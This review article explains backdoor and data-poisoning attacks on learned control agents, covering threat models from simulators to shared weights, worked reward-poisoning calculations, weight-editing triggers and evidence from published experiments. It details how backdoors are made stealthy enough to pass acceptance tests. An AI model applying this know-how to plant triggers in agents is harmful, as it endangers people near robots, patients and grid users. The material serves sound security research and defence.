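# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on learned agents in robotics, healthcare and smart-grid control

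## What is a backdoored agent?

A backdoored agent is a learned decision-making system that does its job properly until a particular signal, called the trigger, appears in what it observes. It then takes the action an attacker wants, called the target action. The attacker plants this behaviour during training by tampering with what the system learns from. An agent here is anything that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a warehouse robot, a program that recommends drug doses, or a controller that switches power lines.

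The idea comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US road signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a special sticker. *TrojDRL* (2019) is usually credited with extending the idea from classifiers to agents, by attacking agents that play Atari games. Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) at GE Research had posted a smaller demonstration, *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, a month earlier, and each team believed it was the first.

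### How an agent learns to act

A robot that carries bins through a warehouse has to brake for obstacles. It might read its laser scanner and its speed ten times a second, each time choosing to accelerate, hold its speed or brake. Each choice puts it in a new situation, such as a little further down the aisle or stopped in front of a pallet. During training, it also receives a number called the reward, which might be one point for each step of progress and minus 100 for a collision.

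Researchers model this loop as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The policy, π(a | s), is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Most of the attack literature concerns agents that use a neural network to compute the policy.

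Strictly speaking, a robot has only sensor readings, never the state itself. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the state, which is the full configuration of the robot and its surroundings, from the observation, which is what the sensors report of it. Papers on backdoors mostly use "state" for whatever the agent reads. The distinction matters in practice to an attacker because a trigger can be a real object in the aisle or a change in the sensor readings alone.

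The return adds up the rewards of a run and counts later ones for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot will hit a pallet in three steps unless it brakes. Rolling on earns one point now but leads to a later penalty worth 0.99³ × 100, or about 97, today. Braking gives up the point but avoids the penalty. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return. The value V(s; π) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows π, and Q(s, a; π) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows π. In front of the pallet, Q is much higher for braking than for accelerating, so a well-trained policy brakes. To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to reverse that ordering for observations that contain the trigger and leave it unchanged for all others.

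### Poisoning, backdoors and attacks on a running agent

Data poisoning is a broader category than backdoor attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as an attack in which someone controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. An agent also learns from rewards and often from a simulator, and tampering with those is also poisoning. Poisoning does not require a trigger. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) considers an attacker who changes the rewards in a stored dataset as little as possible to make the learner arrive at a policy the attacker chose. A warehouse robot poisoned this way might brake late for everything, which its owner would probably notice within the first week.

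A backdoored agent misbehaves only at moments the attacker picks. Formally, a trigger function δ turns an ordinary observation s into a triggered one, δ(s). *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines this function as overwriting a few chosen components of the observation with fixed values. The trigger in *TrojDRL* was a small patch in the upper-left corner of the game screen, and for the warehouse robot it could be a printed pattern on a box. An opponent's behaviour can also be a trigger. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes earlier work on two-player contests in which a certain sequence of moves by the opponent activates the hidden policy.

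In a test-time attack, the attacker looks for input distortions that happen to mislead an agent whose training was not tampered with. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) does this to agents that manage electricity use. Its most damaging attack more than tripled power consumption, though the distortions in the observations were obvious. Gu and colleagues call such weaknesses bugs in non-malicious models. A backdoor attacker instead chooses the trigger first and then trains the model to respond to it, which leaves more freedom to pick something inconspicuous. However, the attacker must also get the trigger in front of the deployed system. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

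Falsifying sensor data is also different from backdooring an agent, although reports on power systems often group both as attacks on AI. *Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids* (2024) models an attacker who falsifies the temperature readings of internet-connected heating and cooling units at the most unstable point of a grid. This attacker does not corrupt a learned policy. The paper's learned agent defends the grid by adjusting the thresholds of the voltage protection.

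| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the warehouse robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning without a trigger | Training data, rewards or simulator | Brakes late for every obstacle |
| Backdoor | Training, and later one thing in the robot's view | Brakes normally, but accelerates at the printed pattern |
| Test-time attack | Observations of an honestly trained robot | Brakes normally until it meets a distortion that exploits a flaw in its policy |
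| False sensor data | Readings on their way to the controller | Drives on because the scanner reports a clear aisle, as any controller would |

*TrojDRL* distinguishes a backdoor from ordinary fragility by checking that an honestly trained agent does about as well with the trigger as without it. In Breakout, a paddle-and-ball game, the honest agent lasted on average 723 game states before losing a life with the trigger, a patch, continuously on the screen, and 613 without it. Both figures vary so much between runs that the difference means little. An agent with a planted backdoor lasted 660 states without the patch and 24 with it. Since the patch had no clear effect on the honest agent, its effect on the backdoored agent must have come from training.

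### The attacker's two aims

Those Breakout figures contain both things that an attacker wants. Write π for the policy that honest training would have produced, π′ for the poisoned one and a⁺ for the target action. Li and colleagues state the problem as follows:

maximise E[ π′(a⁺ | δ(s)) ]

subject to E[ |V(s; π′) − V(s; π)| ] ≤ ε

E is the average over ordinary states s. The upper line defines attack success. When the trigger is added to any ordinary observation, the poisoned policy should choose the target action with a probability close to one. The lower line defines stealth. Without the trigger, the poisoned policy should be worth as much as the clean one, to within a small margin ε. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) uses nearly the same pair, but minimises the difference in value instead of setting a limit on it. When actions are continuous, as with a steering angle, an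 exact match is too unlikely to require, so *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) minimises the distance between the action taken and the target.

Researchers measure both aims in experiments. The attack success rate is how often the agent does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. In the *SleeperNets* experiments, Rathbun and colleagues recorded a normal run, added the trigger to every observation in it and computed the probability that the agent would take the target action. The rate does not measure harm. A robot that brakes every time the trigger appears has a success rate of 100 percent, even if the aisle is empty and braking only delays it by a few seconds.

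Benign return is the return of the poisoned agent when no trigger is present, usually compared with that of a clean agent trained on the same task. The poisoning rate is the share of training steps or samples that the attacker alters, and it tends to be small. *TrojDRL* needed 20,000 poisoned states out of 80 million, or 0.025 percent. *Angel or Demon* (2026), a recent comparison across nine standard tasks, capped the rate at 0.4 percent.

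Stealth lets a poisoned agent pass acceptance testing. An owner tests an agent by running it on its task and measuring the return, and the lower formula limits how much the backdoor can change that return. Gu and colleagues described the same situation for classifiers, in which the customer holds back some test images and accepts the model if its accuracy on them reaches an agreed level. The attacker never sees those images, but the backdoored model can still pass because they contain no trigger. The road-sign network that Gu and colleagues backdoored lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images.

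Longer testing of the same kind does not help much. In the theory in both their papers, Rathbun and colleagues assume that triggers never occur among the task's ordinary states. If that holds, a million hours of normal driving will not include one. Attackers can fail to achieve this, however, and Yang and colleagues warn of unintentional triggers, which are innocent patterns that happen to set off the hidden behaviour and reveal it.

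A small loss of performance is not much of a clue that an agent has a backdoor, either. Across six tasks, the agents poisoned with *SleeperNets* kept at least 96.5 percent of the clean return. The lowest figure came from a simulated driving task called Safety Car and had a standard deviation of 25.4 percent, so anyone who noticed the 3.5 percent loss would reasonably attribute it to random variation between training runs.

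### What sequential decisions add

An agent's mistake changes what it sees next, whereas a classifier that misreads a road sign gets the same next picture regardless. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quantify this effect for agents that learn by copying an expert. Suppose the agent errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits. Over T steps, it can make as many as εT² mistakes on average, compared with about εT if its mistakes did not affect what it saw next. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 mistakes rather than 0.1.

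*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth in error to the learner's inability to recover from mistakes. One mistake takes it to a state the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy. The problem can be much worse for machines that move. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for some control systems the error grows exponentially with the length of the run, even when the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away quickly. Their result covers smooth and fairly simple policies that learn from recorded demonstrations alone. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth, and so can plain copying if the demonstrations are varied enough.

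This work studies unintended errors, not attacks. Applying it to backdoors is a small inference, because a trigger lets an attacker cause an error at a chosen moment. If the printed pattern makes the warehouse robot accelerate for half a second in front of a pallet, the policy goes back to braking once the pattern is out of view. But the robot is now faster and closer to the pallet than it ever was in training, and there may be no good action left. How bad this gets depends on the task. Ross and colleagues also show that where a competent policy can recover within a few steps, and the learner has trained on the situations it gets into, the total loss from errors grows only in proportion to the length of the run. Those conditions hold for a robot in a wide, empty aisle, but not for one at a loading dock with people nearby.

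Some agents also have memory, and for those the trigger need not stay in view. Yang and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid full of holes while seeing only the squares next to it. In one run, they showed it the trigger only at step 12. It had been heading for its owner's destination, but then it headed for the attacker's. They add that an attacker could delay the change in behaviour until a critical decision. Anyone investigating a resulting accident would then have to look well before it to find the cause.

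Training is sequential too. A classifier's training pictures are collected before learning begins, but an agent that learns by trial and error produces its own data, because its current policy determines which situations it encounters and so what it learns about next. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) cites this feedback loop as one reason systems that learn as they go are easy to poison. If a few false rewards make cutting corners look attractive, the warehouse robot will cut more corners and collect more experience of doing so, and the attacker doesn't need to tamper with that later experience.

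The loop can also work against the attacker. When Li and colleagues inserted triggers from the start of training in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the attack success rate rose quickly, but performance on the task stayed near zero throughout, so the agent would never pass acceptance testing.

### Why robots, hospitals and power grids are exposed

An agent that learns by trial and error fails many times, and failures on real equipment or real people are dangerous, expensive or both. Developers therefore train agents in artificial environments, which they seldom build entirely themselves.

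In robotics, the training environment is a simulator. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that a two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions before it walks steadily. On hardware, that would mean months of continuous operation, with wear, falls and someone standing by to pick the robot up. *SLAC* (2025) reports that popular algorithms need up to billions of samples. Aljalbout and colleagues describe how modern simulators run thousands of virtual robots at once, faster than real time. They also stress that no simulator matches reality exactly and that robots often perform worse in the real world. This gives an attacker some cover, because a team that sees its new robot behave oddly can attribute the behavior to the mismatch between simulation and reality.

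Rathbun and colleagues show that trusting a simulator can produce a backdoored agent. Their small wheeled robot, trained in a simulator they had altered, normally crosses an intersection safely past another vehicle. When the trigger appears, it accelerates and crashes.

A hospital cannot let a program experiment on patients to find out which doses work, so medical developers use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from records of past decisions. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this for drugs that clear excess fluid from the body, in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. They used records of 36,570 stays at one Michigan hospital, with a reward of 100 if the patient left alive and minus 100 if the patient died. They trained the policy on records from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on records from 2019, so the training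 and test data came from the same archive.

Many groups have no archive of their own and use a public one. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, learned a steroid policy from MIMIC-IV, a shared database of hospital records. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* describes a system for ventilator settings that learned from more than 26,000 cases in MIMIC and a second database, eICU. Tampering with such a database would reach everyone who trains an agent on it. *BAFFLE* (2022), a study of poisoned datasets for offline learning, states more generally that the attacker need not know which agent will use the data, because the backdoor is in the data itself.

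There is also a strong reason to train power-grid agents in simulators, since a prolonged overload can permanently damage a transmission line. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of training tasks developed with grid operators and built on Grid2Op, a simulator from the French operator RTE. An agent has to keep a grid running for a month in five-minute steps, which requires more than 8,000 consecutive decisions. Disconnecting a line is one of its ordinary actions, so an attacker would not need to teach it anything unusual. These are research tasks, and when the paper was written, human operators still changed the layout of real grids by hand.

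All three fields also depend on models that other people have trained. Training a large network is expensive, so developers often download one and adapt it to the job. To test whether adaptation removes a backdoor, Gu and colleagues took their poisoned network, which had learned US road signs, and retrained it on Swedish ones. The retrained network was 25 percent less accurate on average when the old trigger appeared.

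## Who could tamper with an agent's training?

Many people and companies contribute to a warehouse robot's policy before the robot is deployed. One company writes the simulator, another rents out the computers used for training, volunteers maintain the software libraries, and a stranger may have uploaded the network that the developers started from. Each has access to a different part of the process, which determines the attacks they could carry out.

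NIST names most of these kinds of access. Besides control of the training and test data, its list includes "model control", which means changing the model's parameters, and "source code control", which means changing the learning algorithm or the libraries it uses. "Query access" is the ability to send inputs to the finished model and read its outputs. NIST also lists "label limit", a restriction under which the attacker can change training examples but not their labels. The list suits classifiers better than agents, since it has no entry for rewards or simulators.

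### The simulator

A simulator's developer controls what the agent experiences, but often not its rewards. Rathbun and colleagues point out in their work on malicious simulators that common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet only take in actions and return states. The team training the robot computes the reward in its own code. The simulator's developer can therefore change what the robot appears to see and what happens after each action, but can't read or alter the rewards. This restriction is similar to NIST's label limit, but applies to rewards instead of labels.

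The developer also doesn't know what a customer will train the robot to do, so the attack has to work for any task. Earlier backdoor attacks all relied on access to rewards. Rathbun and colleagues built Daze for this situation, and it works without that access.

### The training machine

An intruder on the computer that runs the training, or the cloud company that owns the computer, can also access the rewards. In the *SleeperNets* paper, Rathbun and colleagues distinguish two ways of using this access.

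An inner-loop attacker works while the episode is running. At each step, the attacker reads the observation before the agent does and decides whether to poison it. To poison it, the attacker adds the trigger, waits for the agent to act, and replaces the reward with a bonus for the target action or a penalty for any other. In some versions, the attacker also swaps the agent's action for another before the simulator carries it out. The attacker has to decide immediately, without knowing how the episode will end, such as whether a warehouse robot will reach the end of the aisle or hit a pallet. An attacker who controls only the simulator is in the same position but has no access to the rewards.

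An outer-loop attacker lets the episode finish and then edits the recording before the agent learns from it. By then the attacker can see every state, action and reward, choose which steps to poison, and calculate how much reward the agent earned after each step. This information makes the attack much more effective. In a simulated highway-merging task with 0.5 percent of steps poisoned, Rathbun and colleagues' outer-loop attack succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time. The inner-loop method from *TrojDRL* succeeded 57 percent of the time, even though its reward bonus and penalty were twice as large.

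In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues argued that outer-loop attacks require no more access than inner-loop attacks, since either attacker must already have infiltrated the machine. In their 2026 paper on simulators, the same three researchers and a new co-author wrote that outer-loop attacks often need malware that can reach the training machine's memory. The later view is more convincing, because an inner-loop attack can run in a simulator outside the training program, whereas an outer-loop attack has to access episodes stored inside that program.

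### Software components

An attacker can tamper with training without breaking in if developers install the malicious code themselves. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025; published by the AI conference AAAI in March 2026) introduces one such attack, TrojanentRL. The attack is hidden in the rollout buffer, which stores the agent's recent observations, actions and rewards until the next learning update. Developers usually take this component from a public library and seldom inspect its code. When the altered buffer detects a white trigger in the corner of the game screen, it changes the reward to favour the attacker's target action. The attack poisoned at most 0.025 percent of the training samples.

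The buffer is not part of the finished agent, but it shapes the agent's weights. If the developers become suspicious and retrain from scratch with the same software, the buffer will poison the new agent too, even if they use a different kind of network. Retraining with a clean copy of the library would remove the backdoor.

Vyas and colleagues describe TrojanentRL as needing far less privilege than earlier attacks, but this is true only of how the attacker gets in. The attacker has to get an altered library published and installed, and never touches the victim's machine after that. Once the code is running, by their own comparison, it alters states, actions and rewards, while *SleeperNets* alters only states and rewards.

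### Stored data

The supplier of an offline dataset sees each episode as completely as an outer-loop attacker does, and can spend as long as they like editing it. They can't see the training itself, including how the customer will clean the data. This may matter less than it seems, because the backdoors in the *BAFFLE* study of offline datasets persisted when the agent was trained further on clean data, as Vyas (2025) notes in the thesis *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

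Outsiders can sometimes tamper with stored data too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on AI backdoors, describes how they could do this to large public datasets spread over many web servers. When one of the web domains expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the files, and developers who still trust the address will download the replacements. This method would not work on a hospital archive, but staff with editing access could alter the data there.

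Language-model agents often learn from recordings of earlier attempts at a task, such as filling in a form on a website. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes an attacker who cannot alter these recordings directly but can tamper with the environment where the developer makes them. The attacker must know the format of the agent's observations and which actions it can take, but does not need access to the model's weights. An altered website could therefore poison a dataset even if the dataset's owner never gave an outsider access to it.

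### Finished weights

Someone who supplies a pretrained model has what NIST calls model control. They can change every parameter, but they see none of the customer's observations or rewards.

*When the World Lies* (2026) studies an attacker who supplies a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. The attacker trains a backdoor into the model before releasing it and has no access afterwards. The customer then either trains a policy on the model's predictions or uses the model to compare possible plans. These two uses need different attacks, so the attacker has to know which one the customer will choose, but does not have to know the task.

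Vyas and colleagues' other attack, InfrectroRL, needs no training and no data. The attacker downloads a trained policy, edits some of its weights and uploads it again under a similar name, which takes minutes of computing rather than hours or days. The edit turns one neuron in the first layer into a switch that reads only the pixels where the trigger will appear. The attacker sets each trigger pixel to its highest or lowest possible value, whichever excites the neuron more. With these choices, the neuron's output can be written as

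q = max(0, λ − Σ |wₙ(sₙ − Δₙ)|)

where sₙ is the brightness of pixel n, Δₙ is its brightness in the trigger, wₙ is the weight on it, and λ is a small positive number that the attacker picks. When the trigger matches exactly, the sum is zero and the neuron outputs λ. Later layers amplify that signal until it decides the action. On an ordinary image the sum is larger than λ, so the neuron stays silent.

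To set off the backdoor at run time, the attacker must keep the sum in the same formula within λ. Suppose λ is 0.1, the weights are all 1 and brightness runs from 0 to 1. If nine trigger pixels are each off by 0.02, the sum is 0.18, which is too large to set off the backdoor. In a video game the attacker can write exact pixel values, and Vyas and colleagues found that the choice of λ made no difference there. A printed pattern seen by a robot's camera in a dim warehouse would rarely match so closely. A larger λ would allow more error, but more images without the trigger would then set off the backdoor by accident.

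What does the edit cost in normal performance? On inputs without the trigger, the altered policy behaves like the original with the switch neurons removed. Vyas and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss for a simple network:

|J(π) − J(πₚ)| ≤ 2r [ γδ/(1 − γ)² + B/(σ(1 − γ)) ]

J is the expected return, π the original policy, πₚ the policy without those neurons, and r the largest possible reward. B measures the weights that the attacker removes, σ the randomness in the policy's actions, and δ how differently the environment develops under the two policies. The limit is loose. With γ at 0.99, the part containing B is 200rB/σ. If rewards lie between 0 and r, no return can exceed 100r, so the limit is informative only if B is less than half of σ. The proof also doesn't cover convolutional networks, which are usually used to process game screens, so the measured results are better evidence.

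Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari games over 150 test episodes. In the table, "benign return" is a percentage of a clean agent's return, and "return lost" is how much the return falls when the trigger appears.

| Game | TrojanentRL: benign return | TrojanentRL: return lost | TrojanentRL: attack success | InfrectroRL: benign return | InfrectroRL: return lost | InfrectroRL: attack success |
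|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Breakout | 98% | 41% | 30% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Qbert | 90% | 71% | 31% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 98% | 78% | 23% | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 76% | 99% | 97% | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Beam Rider | 91% | 92% | 100% | 94% | 76% | 100% |

InfrectroRL gave the attacker almost perfect control in every game. Under TrojanentRL, the agent took the target action less than a third of the time in Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders, although the trigger still ruined much of its play. *TrojDRL* did about as badly in those three games, so moving the attack into the buffer did little to weaken it. Neither attack was reliably stealthy; for example, a Seaquest agent that has lost 24 percent of its normal return might well fail an acceptance test.

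Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. For *TrojDRL* in Breakout, Vyas and colleagues measured 27 percent, while Rathbun and colleagues measured 99.8 percent for a version that does not change the agent's actions. Vyas and colleagues counted target actions while the agent played with the trigger present, whereas the *SleeperNets* experiments counted them on recordings of normal play.

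### Shared training

Several organisations may train agents separately and combine what they have learned. A dishonest participant sees its own states and rewards and whatever policies the others share, and it can alter the policy it passes on. NIST calls this model poisoning. Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, consider a system that averages the participants' policies:

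π(a | s) = (1/N) Σ πᵢ(a | s)

Averaging the participants' policies weakens a backdoor planted by a single attacker. If one policy in ten always accelerates when the trigger appears and the others never do, the combined policy accelerates only 10 percent of the time. A policy that contains the whole backdoor may also look suspicious to the other participants. Gao and colleagues therefore divide the trigger among several dishonest participants. Each one trains its policy to respond to one part of the trigger, so each policy looks nearly normal, and the average approximates the full backdoor.

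Their theorem averages only poisoned policies, so it does not establish how many honest participants the attack can withstand. In their introductory example, agents learn to avoid the shortest path through a maze as if something blocked it, and they take the detour even in a maze with no obstacle. This is poisoning but not quite a backdoor, because it has no trigger.

### What is left to do after deployment

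Once the robot is in use, most of these attackers no longer have access to it, but they still have to show it the trigger.

| Attacker | What they can see | What they can alter | What they must do at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator developer | States and actions, usually not rewards | Observations and what follows each action | Find a robot trained in the simulator and show it a trigger chosen before its task was known |
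| Inner-loop attacker on the training machine | Current state, action and reward, but not the rest of the episode | Observations and rewards, sometimes actions | Show the trigger to this particular agent |
| Outer-loop attacker with access to training memory | Whole episodes, including rewards | Recorded states and rewards | Show the trigger to this particular agent |
| Supplier of a software component | Whatever passes through the component, which for a rollout buffer includes states, actions and rewards | The same | Find an agent trained with the component and show it the trigger |
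| Supplier of an offline dataset | Whole recorded episodes, but not the training | Anything in the records | Find an agent trained on the data and make the trigger appear in its inputs |
| Supplier of a pretrained model | The weights, but none of the customer's states or rewards | The weights | Find out who uses the model and reproduce the trigger accurately enough |
| Dishonest participant in shared training | Its own episodes and the shared policies | The policy it shares | Show the agent the trigger, including any parts that other participants taught |

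Attackers such as simulator developers and model suppliers can plant a backdoor without breaking in, but they tend to know the least about where it will end up. Someone who breaks into the training machine knows exactly which agent carries it.

An attacker can also tamper with a learned system after it is deployed. NIST describes industrial plants whose operators retrain their cyberattack detectors on data from the running plant, because its normal behaviour drifts. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a later attack. Vyas also studied an attack that uses Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in a computer's memory, to change the weights of an agent trained without tampering while it runs. The thesis lists moving this attack from simulation to real hardware as future work.

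### Which assumptions are too strong?

Researchers in this field often criticise one another's assumptions, and sometimes their own. In their paper on simulators, Rathbun and colleagues call the assumptions of earlier attacks "unrealistically invasive". Their examples are their own *SleeperNets* and an attack that needs complete control of training. In the *SleeperNets* paper, they had already objected to BadRL, which poisons the states where the target action would do the most harm. To find those states, the attacker must train a network on the victim's task, which is unlikely to be possible if the task is proprietary.

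Vyas and colleagues are more critical, and consider the existing methods highly impractical outside academic settings because the attacker would have to infiltrate a secure training pipeline, reverse-engineer private code and write scripts that nobody notices. They also list *SleeperNets* as requiring the probabilities of each next state. This seems to be a mistake, because the published algorithm works from recorded episodes and Rathbun and colleagues' own table does not include that requirement.

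TrojanentRL also relies on a strong assumption, that developers will not inspect or change the buffer. Vyas and colleagues argue that people leave such code alone because small changes can hurt performance. One of the two papers they cite for this introduced Mamba, a type of neural network for processing sequences, and is not a study of how people treat reinforcement-learning code. The thesis reports better evidence from a user study by Langford and colleagues, in which practitioners were very unlikely to spot backdoors hidden in peripheral parts of a codebase.

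Break-ins are also plausible. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz got into SAP's cloud platform for AI and reached customers' private files. The researchers reported the flaws to SAP so that the company could fix them. They also found similar weaknesses at Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. But an intruder with that much access could also steal the model or sabotage it. A backdoor is worth the extra effort only to someone who wants to control the agent later and expects to be able to show it the trigger.

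### Documented incidents

Criminals and pranksters have already used some of these routes, though not to plant backdoors in policies. Vyas describes how someone uploaded a package called torchtriton to Python's public package index in December 2022. It had the same name as an internal component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Computers that installed PyTorch's nightly test version downloaded this package instead of the real one, and it sent login keys and other private files to an outside server. The uploader later claimed it was security research. TrojanentRL would also need a way to get malicious code onto the victim's computer, but that code would change rewards instead of stealing keys.

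In 2024, people discovered that a contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool found on many Linux systems, had hidden code in it that let an attacker bypass the login check. The contributor had spent a long time earning the project's trust and had become one of its maintainers. The discovery came before the affected versions had spread widely. Computers used to train agents run a great deal of software that, like XZ Utils, is not specific to machine learning.

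Reese and colleagues report that people have uploaded models containing malicious code to public repositories, though those models did not rely on hidden triggers. The closest case to deliberate poisoning by an insider is at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, where an intern allegedly sabotaged a model's training by manipulating code, but few details are public.

In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Tests using their programme's detectors on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is only modestly reassuring, because they also say some of their methods work much less well on large models.

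None of the incidents described here, all from before 2025, involved tampering with a control agent. The closest is from 2019, when Tesla accused former engineers of taking code for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to a new employer. Reese and colleagues argue that insiders with this kind of access could also hide triggers in the models they work on.

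## How does poisoned training teach a hidden behaviour?

To teach an agent a bad action, an attacker has to make that action look better in the training data than it is. The most direct way is to change the rewards, which works even without a trigger.

### Poisoning without a trigger

Suppose the attacker wants the agent to follow a bad policy all the time. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* gives an example with two states, A and B. In either state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0. With γ at 0.9, staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Moving once and then staying is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9, so an agent trained on the original data stays. The attacker swaps the rewards in the stored data, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1. Moving every time is now worth 10, while staying once and then moving every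 time is worth 9, so an agent trained on the altered data moves back and forth between A and B forever.

If a task is small enough to list every state and action in a table, this kind of attack is always possible. The reason is that returns determine rewards:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An attacker can fill in a table of Q values that gives the target action the highest value in every state, then use the formula to calculate rewards that would produce those values. The proof assumes that the attacker has the whole dataset, knows how the learner works and can change rewards by any amount.

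An attacker who wants to avoid notice would look for the smallest change to the rewards that satisfies

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

where π† is the target policy and ε is a safety margin. The cost depends on how bad the target policy is. Let Δ be the furthest that the target action falls behind the best alternative in any state, plus ε. Even if the attacker spreads the changes as evenly as possible, the largest one must be at least ½(1 − γ)Δ, and it never needs to exceed ½(1 + γ)Δ. In the two-state example, the target action is behind by 1 and the margin is 1, so Δ is 2 and the limits are 0.1 and 1.9. The swap changed each reward by 1. A policy that is slightly worse than the best one is therefore cheap to teach, and a disastrous one costs more.

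The changes can be very small. In another experiment, a simulated vehicle learned from 400 recorded steps to drive to a point one unit away from its proper destination. The false rewards differed from the true ones by about 0.04 on average, while a typical reward had a magnitude of about 5.6. But the vehicle's controller could only learn policies of a certain linear form, so the attacker had to choose a target policy of that form.

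### When reward poisoning fails

Most agents face too many states to list in a table, so they must generalise from one state to another. This limits what an attacker can teach them. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked out the limits for linear Markov decision processes in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*. In these tasks, numbers called features describe each combination of state and action, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Changing one weight therefore changes the reward for every combination that has that feature.

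The attacker looks for false weights that give the target policy the largest possible margin ε, under three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's return beats that of every other action by at least ε.
- The target actions keep their true rewards, so the attacker has nothing left to change once the agent obeys.
- The weights stay within a size limit, √d.

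Poisoning can succeed with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than the number of training episodes if and only if the largest achievable ε is above zero. The agent then follows the target policy in all but a shrinking share of episodes. If that value is zero or negative, at least one standard learning algorithm will not learn the target policy this reliably unless the attacker keeps changing the rewards for as long as training lasts.

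For example, suppose a warehouse robot's reward is a single weight multiplied by its speed, and the attacker wants it to drive at half speed. The attacker must leave the reward for half speed at its true value, which fixes the weight. Full speed then earns twice the reward, and the attacker can't change that. If the reward also had a weight for noise, and only full speed was noisy, the attacker might succeed by penalising noise.

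Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on three simulated control tasks, including Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot that the attacker wanted to run backwards. They trained a network to find linear features for each task and used those features to calculate ε. The agent learned the attacker's policy in 97 to 100 percent of the cases where the calculation predicted success, and the attack failed in 88 to 93 percent of the cases where it predicted failure.

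This test is useful, but it can't certify a task as safe. The learned features differed between training runs, so the same task could appear vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The guarantee also covers only the linear approximation, not the original task.

A trigger lets the attacker avoid some of these limits. If triggered observations never occur in normal operation, the attacker can set their rewards almost independently of all the others. But the ordinary task continues after a triggered observation, so the false reward must outweigh any later reward the agent loses by taking the attacker's chosen action.

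### A fixed bonus and penalty

*TrojDRL* adds the trigger to the agent's observation at regular intervals during training and replaces the reward that follows:

r′ = +c if the agent takes the target action, and −c otherwise

The value of c was 1. The attack includes a penalty because the algorithm it targets learns by comparing each action with the average for that state. If every triggered state led to a bonus, the agent might learn that triggered states are good to be in, rather than that one action is better than the rest.

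In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker also overrides the agent's choices, forcing the target action in half of the poisoned states and a different action in the other half, so that the agent experiences both the bonus and the penalty. The override made little difference in Breakout, where the backdoored agent with the trigger on screen lasted an average of 24 game states with the override and 26 without it. A third version forces random actions and always rewards them, which teaches the agent to act randomly when it sees the trigger.

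Whether a fixed bonus works depends on how much future return the agent loses by taking the target action. Suppose the warehouse robot is approaching a pallet that carries the trigger. Braking, the right action, leads to a future return of 10. Accelerating, the target action, leads to a crash and a future return of 0. For simplicity, the true reward for the step is zero, and the future returns already include the discount.

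With c at 1, the robot compares:

- braking: −1 + 10 = 9
- accelerating: 1 + 0 = 1

It brakes, and ignores the trigger. With c at 6, it compares:

- braking: −6 + 10 = 4
- accelerating: 6 + 0 = 6

Now it learns the backdoor. In general, c must be more than half the difference between the two future returns, so here c must be more than 5.

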